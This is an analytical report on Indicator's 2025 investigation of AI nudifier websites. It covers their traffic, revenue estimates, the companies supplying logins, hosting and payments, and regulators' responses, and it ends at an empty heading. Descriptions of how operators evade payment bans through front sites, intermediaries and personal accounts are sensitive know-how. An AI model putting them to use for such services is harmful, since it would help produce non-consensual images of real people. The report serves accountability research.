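# Indicator's July 2025 investigation of AI nudifier websites: traffic, revenue and the companies behind the services they use

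## What nudifier websites sell and how Indicator studied them

A nudifier is a website or app that uses AI to make a fake nude or sexual image from a photograph of a real person. On 14 July 2025 Indicator, a small publication about digital deception, published an investigation of 85 websites that sell this service. Indicator estimated that the nudifier economy may be worth up to $36 million a year. It also found that most of the sites relied on ordinary technology companies, including Amazon, Cloudflare and Google, to deliver their pages or log their customers in. Wired's Matt Burgess reported the findings separately on the same day.

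Researchers call the images these sites produce synthetic nonconsensual intimate imagery, or synthetic NCII. NCII is any sexual or nude image made or shared without the consent of the person shown, and "synthetic" means that AI made it. The people shown are mostly women and girls, who have no part in the transaction and may never find out about it.

### What the customer pays for

The customer uploads a photo of a clothed person, and an image model running on the site's computers returns a version in which that person appears naked. In June 2025, Indicator reported that a growing number of sites could also turn one photo into a picture of the person in a sex pose or into a short explicit video.

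Nudifier sites sell convenience. Anyone can download an open-source image model for free, but running one takes hardware, patience and some skill. In *A Revealing Picture*, a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, Santiago Lakatos (2023) argued that these free models were the main reason the trade had grown, because providers could now cheaply make photorealistic fakes for customers who would otherwise have had to host and maintain a model themselves. People who can do that work themselves are less impressed by the sites. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan, where the more technical makers of these images gather, and found that 30% of reactions to links for commercial nudifiers were negative, while about 90% of reactions to shared add-on files for the free models were positive.

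Sites sell either monthly subscriptions or packs of credits, which customers exchange for images. Matthew Patane's 2026 report for Graphika, *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, lists coins, tokens and "gems" among the names for these credits. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study of 181 sites, found that most give away a few images before charging, and that an image can cost as little as $1. Any visitor can see the prices, but an outsider estimating a site's income has to make an assumption about how many packs it sells.

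The sites also pay other people to find customers. In an affiliate programme, an outsider posts a link with a code that identifies them, and the site pays them a commission when somebody follows the link or buys through it. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes commissions as high as 50%. Referral schemes reward existing customers for bringing in new ones through the same kind of link, sometimes with credits instead of cash.

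This gives a nudifier a sales force it doesn't have to manage, but it also leads to a lot of spam. Medeiros and colleagues collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about AI-made sexual content and found that 3,683 mentioned at least one of 54 commercial nudifiers. Patane found people who were probably affiliates planting PDF advertisements on the websites of universities and US state agencies, because search engines tend to trust those addresses.

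One prominent service claims that its affiliates have made $2.6 million. Patane could not verify this, and a company trying to recruit affiliates has a reason to exaggerate. If the claim were true and the service paid affiliates no more than 50% of what customers spent, they would have brought in at least $5.2 million in sales over the life of the programme.

### How common the abuse is

Estimates of how many people appear in these images vary widely. Save the Children's *One in 5 young people in Spain report being victims of AI* (2025) summarises the Spanish survey that opens Indicator's article. The survey covered more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 21, and one in five said that somebody had shared AI-made nude images of them without consent while they were under 18.

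Lakatos and his co-author, Alexios Mantzarlis, added that statistics from the UK and the US show a similar reach. That claim looks too strong for the US, at least if "reach" means victims. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a report by the American child-protection nonprofit Thorn, drew on a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. Among those aged 13 to 17, 6% said they had been victims, less than a third of the 20% in the Spanish survey, and 10% said they knew a victim. Part of the gap could come from timing, since the Spanish respondents were looking back on their whole childhood and the American teenagers were still in theirs. Thorn also warns that shame probably leads young people to under-report.

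Newer surveys mostly report figures near the low end. Thorn's next survey, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), covered 1,003 US minors aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025. Of the teenagers surveyed, 4% said someone had made deepfake nudes of them. With samples this small, the drop from 6% to 4% may be due to chance.

UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) has the widest coverage. UNICEF and its partners ran nationally representative household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries, and estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In some of those countries, this was 1 child in 25.

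George Mason University's *Prevalence of Generative AI Sexualized Image Interactions by Adolescents* is the outlier. In it, 36% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 reported that someone had made such an image of them without consent, nine times Thorn's latest figure for US teenagers of the same age. Two independent efforts, one of them with nationally representative samples, suggest a figure of around 4%, or about one child in every classroom, which seems safer to use.

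These figures cover deepfake nudes from any source, including phone apps and bots on the messaging service Telegram, so they don't measure how many images came from websites like the 85 that Indicator examined. They also leave out adult women, whom the sites target too.

### Indicator and the authors

Mantzarlis and Craig Silverman launched Indicator in May 2025, about two months before the investigation came out. Their *Welcome to Indicator!* says the publication aims to give citizens and professionals the skills to identify and fight digital deception. Silverman had been a national reporter at ProPublica and media editor of BuzzFeed News. Mantzarlis founded the International Fact-Checking Network and then, according to Indicator, spent five years in Google's Trust and Safety department, where the work included leading a policy team for Search. That experience is relevant because the investigation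 found that Google was one of the main suppliers to nudifier websites.

Lakatos, an investigative researcher who also wrote the 2023 Graphika report, was the lead author of the July article. Burgess's piece in Wired brought the findings to a much larger audience, but it relied on Lakatos and Mantzarlis's work and is not an independent measurement.

Readers' memberships pay for Indicator, and most of the 3,600-word article is open only to members. In the public introduction, Mantzarlis writes that finishing the story took days of work and got Indicator threatened with a lawsuit in the United Arab Emirates, but he does not say who made the threat or on what grounds.

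### How the study worked

All 85 sites sold synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery as a service. How Lakatos and Mantzarlis chose them is not public, and the footnote to the number is behind the paywall. If these were the biggest sites they could find, the combined traffic would cover most of the market, but the share using Google or Amazon might not hold for smaller operators. If they took whatever a search engine turned up, both figures would have to be interpreted differently.

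ISD found its 181 sites through ordinary search queries and warns that the true number of tools is probably much larger. It also counted face-swap tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards. The difference between 85 sites in 2025 and 181 in 2026 is therefore not a reliable measure of growth.

Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed every site by hand to understand its business model, infrastructure and marketing. A person can see what a site offers, what it charges and which payment logos it displays. Human review also gets around cloaking, in which a site shows a harmless page to automated visitors and the real one to people. Patane found code intended for this on some pages that nudifier advertisements led to.

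The weakness of relying on a site's pages is that they are advertising. ISD found that many nudifiers display the logos of mainstream payment companies to reassure customers, but often send the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. A reviewer who doesn't pay can't tell where the money would go.

Indicator also inspected the sites' source code, the instructions a browser receives when it opens a page. The code is good evidence that a site uses services such as Google's login system, because a "sign in with Google" button only works if the page connects to that system and supplies an identifier that Google has issued to whoever runs the site. It is weaker evidence about hosting, because many sites use a content delivery network, a set of servers that passes a site's pages on to visitors and often hides the computers behind it.

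Indicator's wording reflects this by grouping "hosting or content delivery services" together and saying that the source code "suggests" who provides them. The code also doesn't show how many customers use the Google button or whether anyone at the company knew what the site was for.

Finally, Lakatos and Mantzarlis extracted data about the sites from several third-party platforms, which they do not name in the public introduction. One was probably BuiltWith, which scans websites and lists the technologies it detects, since Indicator credited BuiltWith for its Cloudflare figures in a later audit of leading nudifiers. A service like this makes it practical to check dozens of sites in the same way. But it relies on automated scans, so cloaking can make its results wrong, and its records may be out of date.

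Traffic figures from firms such as Similarweb, which supplied the numbers for Lakatos's 2023 report, are estimates. These firms don't see a website's own logs, so they estimate its audience from samples of people's browsing and other indirect data. The estimates tend to be tolerable for large sites and poor for small ones, and some nudifiers are small. A figure may count visits, meaning every session on a site, or unique visitors, meaning each person or device once in a given period, but neither count shows who paid.

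### What came before

Researchers and reporters had studied these sites before Indicator did. In the Graphika report, dated 8 December 2023, Lakatos identified 34 providers whose websites together drew more than 24 million unique visitors that September. Spam containing referral links to such services had grown by more than 2,000% since the start of the year on platforms including Reddit and X, and 52 Telegram groups that gave access to them had at least 1 million users. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) linked four large nudifiers, traced their finances and identified people behind them. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, by Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024), examined 20 websites. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes it as the first systematic audit of paid nudification services. Mantzarlis had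 spent more than a year on a single network of nudifiers and its advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025, as Indicator reported, Meta, which owns both platforms, sued the Hong Kong company behind that network. The July article also acknowledges the deepfake researcher Henry Ajder and reporting by 404 Media, Der Spiegel, The Guardian and Wired.

The main addition in July 2025 was an estimate of the sites' overall revenue, which Lakatos and Mantzarlis believe is the first. Earlier work had described how sites charged or followed the payments at a handful of them. Lakatos and Mantzarlis also counted the outside companies' services that each site used, in a sample more than four times the size of the one in the 2024 academic study. People had complained for years that big technology firms were propping up this trade. Because the count named the services used on particular websites,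 those firms could check it against their own customer records.

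## How many people the sites reached and how the $36 million was estimated

Over six months, the 85 sites had a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month, Burgess reported in Wired. The United States was the largest source of visitors to the ten most-visited sites, and India, Brazil, Mexico and Germany were also in the top five. The country figures are less reliable than the total because anyone using a VPN, which routes a connection through another country, is counted in the wrong country. ISD gives the same warning about its own estimate of British traffic.

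Thred's *AI ‘nudify’ websites are reportedly making millions* wrongly presents the monthly average of 18.5 million visitors as the total for all six months, which would be about 111 million. The 18.5 million is also not a count of people, because somebody who tries three sites in a month normally adds three to a combined total. Fortune's *Apps that use AI to undress women in photos soaring in use* (2023) misreported an earlier figure this way, giving Graphika's 24 million unique visitors as 24 million people.

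### How outsiders measure a website's traffic

Indicator has not publicly named the supplier of its traffic estimates. Similarweb, one company that makes such estimates, observes browsing on a network of devices and models each site's total traffic from that data.

Similarweb's *Total Visits* defines a visit as lasting until the user has been inactive for more than 30 minutes, with a new visit starting at midnight. According to its *Unique Visitors*, Similarweb counts unique visitors by device rather than by person. If a man opens a nudifier on his laptop at 11.50 pm, is still using it at 12.10 am and returns on the same laptop the next evening, he has made three visits but counts as one unique visitor. If he had used his phone the second evening, he would count as two unique visitors.

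Counting visits instead of unique visitors can give a much larger total. In ISD's 2026 data, the ten busiest sites had about 54 million visits a month, while all 181 sites together had about 40 million unique visitors.

It isn't clear whether Indicator's figure of 18.5 million counts visitors or visits. Burgess wrote "visitors", but Indicator's later articles count visits. The closest independent check is also unclear about its unit. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025) used Similarweb to measure 31 sites and found combined traffic of 20.7 million in May 2025. It calls this figure "visits" in one place and describes the same sites' traffic as "unique visits" in another.

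The 31 sites drew more traffic than Indicator's 85, which could be because the two counts use different units or because one covers a single month and the other is a six-month average. The lists of sites may also differ. The busiest of the 31 had almost 4 million visits, so one large site missing from Indicator's list would be enough to explain the gap. Still, two teams working separately both arrived at roughly 20 million a month, so Indicator's figure is unlikely to be badly wrong.

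Both teams' estimates could still be wrong in the same direction. Jansen, Jung and Salminen compared Similarweb's estimates for 86 ordinary websites with those of Google Analytics, a tool that site owners install to count their own traffic. Similarweb's averages were lower than Google Analytics' by 19.4% for visits and 38.7% for unique visitors. If Indicator's figure came from Similarweb and had the same bias, the true number would be about 23 million if it counts visits, or 30 million if it counts unique visitors.

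I would not rely on that correction for nudifiers, though. Google Analytics also recognises returning visitors by cookies, small files stored in the browser, and counts people again after they delete these files. Nudifier users have more reason than most to do so.

 Very small sites are harder still: ISD could get no traffic data at all for 21 of its 181.

### How traffic becomes revenue

The revenue estimate covers 18 of the 85 sites. Lakatos and Mantzarlis calculated that these 18 made between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in the six months to May 2025. Doubling these figures gives a range of $5.2 million to $36.8 million a year, so the "$36 million" in the headlines is the top of the range, rounded down.

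Most readers will not have learned either fact. Thred reported the $36 million as the figure for all 85 sites, and Indicator's public introduction is easy to read the same way, because Lakatos and Mantzarlis describe their result there as an estimate of the sites' "overall turnover". Their reason for using these 18 sites is not public. These may have been the ones with enough payment traffic to measure.

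The estimate has three inputs, which combine like this for each site:

**revenue = visits sent to payment providers × conversion rate × price paid**

When a customer chooses a package, the nudifier often redirects them to a payment company's page. Traffic firms estimate how many visits pass from one website to another, which gives a rough count of people who reached the payment stage. Lakatos and Mantzarlis had to assume the conversion rate, the share of those people who go on to pay, because outsiders can't see it. They took the price from the subscriptions that each site advertises, then added up the results for the 18 sites to get the total.

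The values Indicator used are behind the paywall, but an example with invented numbers shows how the range can get so wide. If a site sends 10,000 visits to a payment provider in a month, 10% of them end in a purchase and the average price is $10, the site makes $10,000. If 35% end in a purchase and the average price is $20, the same traffic makes $70,000, seven times as much.

The doubling of the price in this example is realistic, because ISD found monthly subscriptions at $9.99 to $19.99 and packs of credits at $9.99 to $49.99. A customer who buys the cheapest pack once brings in far less revenue than one who buys the most expensive.

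### What the range implies per visit

The revenue range works out to about 2 to 17 cents a visit, based on 18.5 million visits a month. This understates what the 18 sites earned per visit, because it divides their revenue by the traffic of all 85 sites.

A better estimate of revenue per visit would require traffic figures for the 18 sites alone, which are not public. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) compares traffic with six months earlier, which implies that ten of the leading sites drew a little under 10 million visits in around April 2025. If the 18 sites together had 10 million visits a month, they made about 4 to 31 cents per visit.

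At an assumed $15 per purchase, the low end of the revenue range requires about 29,000 purchases a month and the high end about 204,000. Given the traffic of all 85 sites, that is one purchase for every 640 visits at the low end and one for every 90 at the high end. Both rates are plausible for a business that gives away its first few images, so this check doesn't rule out either end.

### Is the estimate too low or too high?

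Lakatos and Mantzarlis consider their estimate conservative because it leaves out some sites and any sales made on Telegram. Traffic is very uneven, so the 67 missing sites may matter less than you would expect from their number. The smallest site in Puglielli and Craanen's sample had 375 visits in a month, which at 17 cents each would bring in about $64. The missing sites might add little if the 18 sites in the estimate were the biggest earners, but the omission could be large if those 18 were just the easiest to measure.

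Sales on Telegram are a stronger reason to think the estimate is low. ISD found at least 36 bots that make these images inside the app, where customers can pay without opening a nudifier's website. The method would also miss some website sales, because it counts visits to payment companies. Bellingcat found one large service collecting payments through a video game marketplace, disguised as sales of gaming content, and the count could easily miss those. It could also miss cryptocurrency sent directly to an address shown on the page, and subscription renewals, which a site can charge without a new visit to the payment page.

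Many people, however, reach a payment page and don't pay. Some only want to see the final price, and others change their minds or have a card refused. A buyer who needs three attempts may produce three payment visits and one sale. ISD's researchers followed the payment process on 28 sites without buying anything, and visits like theirs are also part of the traffic. Nobody outside these businesses has the sales records needed to calculate a conversion rate that accounts for all this.

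Doubling a six-month figure to get an annual one could also make the estimate wrong, since a nudifier can lose its payment provider or disappear within weeks. This is probably a smaller problem than the conversion rate, because traffic to the leading sites was roughly steady into the autumn of 2025, while different assumptions about buyers could change the estimate several-fold.

The $36 million is also an estimate of turnover, not profit. Even if it were exactly right, the people running the sites would keep much less, because they have to pay for computing and advertising, and affiliates can take up to half of a sale.

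### Evidence from inside the trade

The best evidence against the low estimate of $5.2 million comes from the German news magazine Der Spiegel, which used a whistleblower and leaked material to report that one of the largest nudifiers had an annual budget of around $3.5 million. If that service was among the 18 sites and its sales covered its budget, the low estimate would leave only $1.7 million a year for the other 17 combined, which seems too little.

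Traffic data also suggest this. Indicator's later figures imply that this service's main address had fewer than a million visits a month between December 2024 and May 2025, the six months covered by the revenue estimate. At that level of traffic, a budget of $3.5 million would come to at least 29 cents a visit, close to the top of the 4 to 31 cents calculated above.

This calculation is rough. It relies on a budget, which is what a business plans to spend and can differ from what it earns. The budget may also cover other websites and Telegram bots whose visitors are missing from the calculation. A large, well-known service may also make more from each visitor than its smaller rivals do. Still, the budget is evidence from inside a business, and it makes the bottom of Indicator's range look too low.

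The unverified claim of $2.6 million in affiliate payouts (not the same $2.6 million as the low end of Indicator's range) offers weaker support. ISD says the programme's top commission is 40%, so the payouts would mean at least $6.5 million in sales through affiliates. Those sales would be spread over the programme's whole life rather than a single year.

Later research has not produced a better revenue estimate for the websites. ISD studied more than twice as many sites as Indicator and traced how they take payment, but did not estimate their total sales. The larger revenue figures published since then are for phone apps. *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project's investigation of the Apple and Google app stores, found nudify apps with more than $122 million in lifetime revenue, according to the analytics firm AppMagic.

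That is more than three times the top of Indicator's annual range, but it covers every year the apps have been on sale. Many of the apps are also general face-swap or photo-editing tools, and their revenue includes money from customers who never made a fake nude. The figure still shows that people spend a large amount of money on apps, which Indicator's estimate of website revenue was not meant to cover.

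## What Google, Amazon, Cloudflare and payment firms provided, and how they responded

A nudifier's customers load its pages, usually log in, and pay. The companies behind these steps deserve more or less blame depending partly on what they could see, which differs a lot between companies that provide a login button, a content delivery network or a payment page.

### Google's sign-in button

Single sign-on lets people log in to a website with an account from another service. To offer Google's version, the site's operator registers with Google as a developer and adds a button to the page. When a visitor clicks the button, Google checks that they are logged in to their Google account and confirms their identity to the site, usually with an email address. The site can then open an account for them without asking for a password.

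Google's sign-in button spares a nudifier's customers a sign-up form that might put them off, and it places a trusted logo on a page that people have good reason to distrust. It may also save the site money, since creating many Google accounts to collect free images takes more effort than making up email addresses.

Lakatos and Mantzarlis found Google's login on 53 of the 85 sites (62%), while Burgess reported 54 (64%) in Wired. The reason for this small difference isn't public.

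Google had known about the problem for almost a year by then. On 29 August 2024, Burgess reported that 16 nudifiers were using sign-in buttons from Google, Apple, Discord and other companies. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Google re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites the article. Apple and Discord said they had removed the developer accounts connected to the sites. Google said it would act against developers who broke its terms. Burgess and Lakatos examined different sets of sites, so the difference between 16 and 53 doesn't measure growth, but the later count shows that the action taken in 2024 hadn't solved the problem. Some nudifiers registered for the login through an intermediary site to avoid detection.

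Google's rules for developers who use its login prohibit illegal content and content that harasses other people. When Burgess asked about Indicator's findings in July 2025, a Google spokesperson said that some of the sites violated its terms, and that its teams were taking action and working on longer-term solutions. All 85 sites sold fake nudes of people who hadn't agreed to them, and it is hard to see how any of them could comply with a ban on harassment. Google may have said "some" because it hadn't finished checking.

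Google later stopped providing the login to 23 of the 53 sites (43%), according to Indicator's own record of its impact. Indicator doesn't say when this happened or why the other 30 kept the button.

The effect on the biggest sites looks small. In late 2025 Indicator checked ten of the leading nudifiers and found that customers could still log in with a Google account on six of them, about the same proportion as in July. The sample is small, and it isn't clear whether Google had missed these six or had cut off some that later returned.

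One of Google's more recent statements suggests that it relies heavily on outsiders to identify sites. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) reports on research by Hany Farid, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan into 88 websites that display deepfake sexual images. These sites are mostly for viewing the images, not making them, but they use many of the same suppliers as nudifiers. Google told Cole that it couldn't investigate without the specific domains.

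That is a fair answer to a study that doesn't name its sites. It is less convincing for the login button, because Google issues an identifier to every developer who uses the button and could search its own records. Intermediary sites make this search harder, but Google could get around them by visiting known nudifiers and checking which identifier their buttons use.

### Who hosted the sites

Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites (73%). This number combines two companies and two services, so it doesn't show who hosted any particular site.

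A nudifier could rent a server from a small hosting company and also sign up with Cloudflare. An outsider would see only Cloudflare's network address and might be unable to identify the hosting company. The site would count among the 62 even though neither Amazon nor Cloudflare hosts it.

Another site might run on Amazon's servers and route its traffic through Cloudflare, and it would also count once. The two companies' services also overlap, because Amazon runs a content delivery network as well as renting out servers, and Cloudflare offers some hosting.

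Later research gives a rough idea of the split between Cloudflare and Amazon. In 2026, ISD found Cloudflare delivering and protecting 104 of its 181 sites, about 58%. If Cloudflare had the same share of Indicator's sample, it served about 49 of the 85 sites, which would leave around 13 that used Amazon alone. These numbers are only a rough guide, because ISD included a wider range of tools.

ISD found another 28 sites using Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Vercel runs largely on Amazon's cloud, so a nudifier can run on Amazon's servers without being a direct Amazon customer.

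ISD also found that Google had issued the security certificates, which browsers need for an encrypted connection, for 58% of the sites. This figure probably overlaps heavily with the Cloudflare figure, because Cloudflare obtains certificates automatically for its customers and Google is one of its suppliers. A nudifier could therefore have a Google certificate without having dealt with Google. ISD's finding that 93 sites used Google Tag Manager, a tool for managing tracking code, is better evidence of a direct link, because somebody normally has to add it to the site on purpose.

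### What Amazon and Cloudflare said

An Amazon Web Services spokesperson told Burgess that its terms require customers to follow applicable laws, and that it acts quickly to review reports of violations and disable prohibited content. Amazon did not say what it would do about the sites in Indicator's sample. In the record of its impact, Indicator credits Google with cutting off 23 nudifiers but lists no similar step by Amazon or Cloudflare.

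A rule against breaking the law may also cover fewer nudifiers than it seems to. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, read 63 US state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly target technology companies or developers. Most target the individuals who create, request or share the images. Under those laws, a nudifier can argue that its customers are the ones breaking the law. A host that wanted to exclude these sites everywhere would do better to ban nudifying services outright.

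Cloudflare had not replied to Burgess when Wired published. It doesn't appear to have responded to Indicator's findings since, and it did not reply to Cole in September 2026.

Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 describes its general approach to abuse, which differs from service to service. The company distinguishes between hosting a site and passing on its pages. Digit reported an earlier dispute in which a charity called BADASS complained that Cloudflare's network hid the hosts of websites showing intimate images, making it harder to help victims get their pictures removed. Cloudflare replied that it was powerless because it did not host the sites.

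This argument has some merit. If Cloudflare drops a website, the site's files stay where they are and the owner can look for another delivery network. Cloudflare also protects sites from attacks that flood them with traffic, so dropping a site can leave it exposed to anyone who wants to knock it offline. A company that dropped sites whenever somebody objected would have great power over what people can publish.

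But Cloudflare is not powerless. It can stop delivering a site's pages, and it can tell a victim or the police who the host is. It has also dropped customers before, including a neo-Nazi site in 2017, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare responds to criticism over relationship with far-right websites*, although the company was defending its policy of serving sites that many people find offensive when the article appeared. The free-speech worry is also much weaker for a site that sells fake nudes than for a political forum.

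According to The Christian Post's *Apple, Roblox, LinkedIn*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, put Cloudflare on its 2024 list of companies it accuses of contributing to sexual exploitation. One of its complaints was that Cloudflare served sites hosting deepfake pornography tools, so Cloudflare can't easily say that nobody told it. As a delivery network, Cloudflare also has to know a site's real address to deliver its pages. It has millions of customers and may not look at what most of them sell, but it can check a site once somebody reports its address.

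WordPress had a better version of the "we don't host it" defence when Farid and colleagues, in the study that Cole covered, named it as one of the main providers to deepfake sites. A spokesperson objected that WordPress is open-source software, which anyone can install on their own server, and that its makers have no access to those sites. Farid answered that WordPress.com, a related business, does host websites. Both are right, one about the software and the other about the hosting business. A count of sites that use free software is little help in working out who could shut them down. Cloudflare, by contrast, has an ongoing relationship with its customers that it can end.

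### Would cutting the sites off work?

Ding and colleagues classify hosting, domain name and login companies as "critical service providers" because nudifiers and deepfake websites need them to function, and they cite Indicator's counts as evidence. Their main example of the effect of losing a provider is MrDeepFakes, a website for sharing deepfake pornography that had more than 650,000 users. It closed in May 2025 after announcing that a critical service provider had "terminated service permanently" and that it had lost too much data to continue.

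The case is striking because years of public criticism had failed to close the site, but I think it is weaker evidence about nudifiers than it first appears. The site did not name the provider, but the loss of data suggests that the provider stored the site's files. A content delivery network or a login service could have withdrawn without causing permanent data loss.

MrDeepFakes also had a lot to lose, because its value lay in a large collection of videos and a forum that users had built up over years. A nudifier mostly needs an image model and a fairly simple website, and can keep copies of both. ISD found that many nudifier sites use modern web software that lets them quickly set up again elsewhere.

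But a site can survive losing Cloudflare, as the harassment forum Kiwi Farms did after the company dropped it in September 2022 following a public campaign. Yen (2025) notes in *Cutting a Hydra's Head* that Kiwi Farms stayed online in November 2025 when a Cloudflare outage disrupted X, ChatGPT and many other services. Unlike Kiwi Farms, a nudifier needs a steady flow of paying customers and loses sales if it goes offline for even a few days.

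ISD seems about right to conclude that a few decisions by companies such as Cloudflare, Google and the domain seller Namecheap could disrupt a large part of the trade, but that the companies would have to coordinate and keep at it because operators can switch suppliers.

A provider that investigates one nudifier could also look for others run by the same people. Otherwise, the operator may send customers to a spare site. Among the 28 sites that ISD studied closely, shared icons alone pointed to at least 12 groups of websites with a common operator, and ten domains used the same Vercel address.

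Nobody has yet tested what a coordinated effort would do. In late 2025, five of the ten leading nudifiers that Indicator checked still used at least one Cloudflare service.

### How the payments got through

Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that some of the 85 sites used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram to accept card payments, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. They don't publicly say how many sites used each company or which payments went through Luxury Fintech, so it would be unfair to assume that all four companies knowingly accepted nudifiers as customers.

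Coinbase is a cryptocurrency exchange, and Mercuryo lets people buy cryptocurrency with a bank card. Telegram is probably on the list because it has an in-app currency called Stars. ISD later found at least four of 28 sites accepting Stars. Customers can buy Stars through Apple's and Google's app stores, so those two companies may process the card payment without seeing that it is for a nudifier.

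An intermediary works in a similar way. The customer clicks "pay" on the nudifier and lands on the intermediary's page. The intermediary takes the money through its own account with the card processor, then passes it on to the nudifier, presumably after taking a cut. If the intermediary describes itself as a software business, the processor sees a sale by a software business. If the payment goes through cryptocurrency, the card company may see only a cryptocurrency purchase.

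Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) documented a simple version of this. AnyDream, an AI image service that people used to make sexual deepfakes, told its users on 6 September 2023 that it could no longer use the payment company Stripe, which bans adult material. By 10 October it was taking payments through Stripe again. It sent customers to a website that looked like a network for remote workers, and that site forwarded them to a Stripe account in the founder's name. The account disappeared shortly after Bellingcat contacted Stripe.

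So the ban had kept the service away from Stripe for about five weeks at most, though it did cause trouble. The service's administrator often complained to users about how hard it was to find and keep a payment provider. In a Reddit post that Bellingcat linked to the founder, the writer said the business made $10,000 a month, all of it through Stripe. An operator that dependent on Stripe has a lot to lose from a closed account, even if it can eventually open another one.

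The four large nudifiers in Bellingcat's 2024 investigation had spread this risk by using, or trying to use, more than a dozen payment providers. One sent buyers to a fake computer repair shop that took payment through PayPal. Several companies acted after reporters showed them what was happening: a PayPal account disappeared, a Stripe account stopped working and Patreon suspended an account. PayPal's terms already prohibited the sale of sexually oriented digital goods.

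Not every account was disguised, however. Bellingcat also found two of the nudifiers taking cryptocurrency through the same Coinbase account, which carried the name of one of the services. Coinbase prohibits the use of its services for adult content, and a basic search of account names might have found this one. Coinbase was still on Indicator's list 17 months later.

By 2026 payment methods had become more varied. ISD detected references to Square on 39 of the 181 sites it studied, Stripe on about 25 and PayPal on 20, but did not confirm that any of these payment options worked. One site with more than a million visitors a month was recruiting people to accept customers' money through their personal payment accounts. On a payment app, such a purchase can look like one person sending money to another.

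ISD found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew nudifiers were using their services. They could plausibly have missed payments that passed through a disguised seller or a stranger's personal account, but it is much less plausible that they missed an account in a nudifier's own name.

Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo, Telegram and Luxury Fintech do not appear to have responded publicly to Indicator's findings, even after US attorneys general cited the findings in a letter to PayPal and other payment platforms. The companies may still have acted without saying so. In 2023, Stripe refused to discuss AnyDream's account, but the account disappeared within days.

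## How officials used the findings and whether the sites lost visitors

On 22 August 2025, less than six weeks after Indicator's article, 47 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about deepfake non-consensual intimate imagery. They asked each company to describe any steps it takes to find and cut off sellers of deepfake tools and images, and to commit to doing more.

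The attorneys general wanted payment companies to look for these sellers instead of waiting for complaints. But they set no deadline and threatened no penalty, and they began by assuring the companies that they respected the First Amendment.

The attorneys general made little use of Indicator's work in their letter. They wrote that they were glad some payment platforms had already taken action, and a footnote to that sentence links to three articles, including Lakatos and Mantzarlis's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. They did not use the $36 million estimate or the count of 85 sites. The citation is slightly odd because the public part of the article names payment companies that nudifiers were still using and doesn't mention any that had cut them off.

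Of the payment companies that Indicator named, only PayPal received the letter, although intermediaries and cryptocurrency firms are often more directly involved in the sale than Visa or Mastercard.

Five of the six companies did not immediately respond when the trade publication Payments Dive asked for comment. Mastercard said it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigates specific cases it sees or hears about. That is mostly a promise to react to reports, and the attorneys general had asked for more. None of the six appears to have published an answer to either request.

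The attorneys general sent a similar letter to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, asking for safeguards such as warnings on their search engines (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). When ISD later searched for these tools on Google, Bing and Yahoo, all three returned links to nudifiers on the first page. Many of the top results were articles recommending particular tools, some published on unrelated websites, including one about crochet.

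### Australia's action against the sites

On 2 September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, formally warned a UK-based company that ran two of the world's most-visited nudifiers. School students had used them to make explicit deepfakes of their classmates. AAP's *Cyber watchdog puts nudifying websites on notice* reported that Australian officials worked on the case with the British regulator Ofcom.

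eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025) accuses the company of lacking effective systems to stop its tools from generating child sexual exploitation material, and of failing to detect such material automatically in what they produced. It also says the company didn't give Australian users the required information about the regulator.

Indicator has reported that eSafety cited its findings, but the published warning doesn't mention Indicator or its revenue estimate. Indicator may mean the press release that eSafety (2025) issued six days later, which says that unnamed "experts" had recently estimated that nudifiers make "tens of millions of dollars". This probably refers to Indicator's estimate, which was new and widely reported. If so, eSafety used only the upper part of the range, since the low end is about US$5 million, or about A$8 million. The legal case didn't depend on the figure.

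In November 2025 the company blocked Australians from three nudifiers, which together had been getting about 100,000 Australian visits a month. The sites later came back under a new owner, with age checks.

The next case relied on Australian codes, in force since March 2026, that require services offering sexually explicit material to keep children out. On 19 May, according to eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* (2026), the regulator ordered another provider to add protections within 14 days. It described the provider as an Argentina-based company that had ignored earlier contact. Possible penalties included a fine of up to A$49.5 million and removal from search results.

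The company withdrew its service and two related ones. Australians could still see the landing pages, but the content was blurred and the login was disabled. In June, eSafety sent a similar order to another nudifier operator, which promised to comply within three weeks.

eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* says that the seven most-used nudifiers in the country have now either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. The seven seem to be the three that returned with age checks, the three that withdrew in 2026 and the one that had promised to comply. That is a lot for one regulator to achieve in nine months, particularly against companies based abroad.

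However, age checks don't protect an adult woman whose colleague uploads her photo. The sites that returned can comply with the age rules and still sell fake nudes of adults. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, concedes that age checks are not a "silver bullet".

### Laws against the tools

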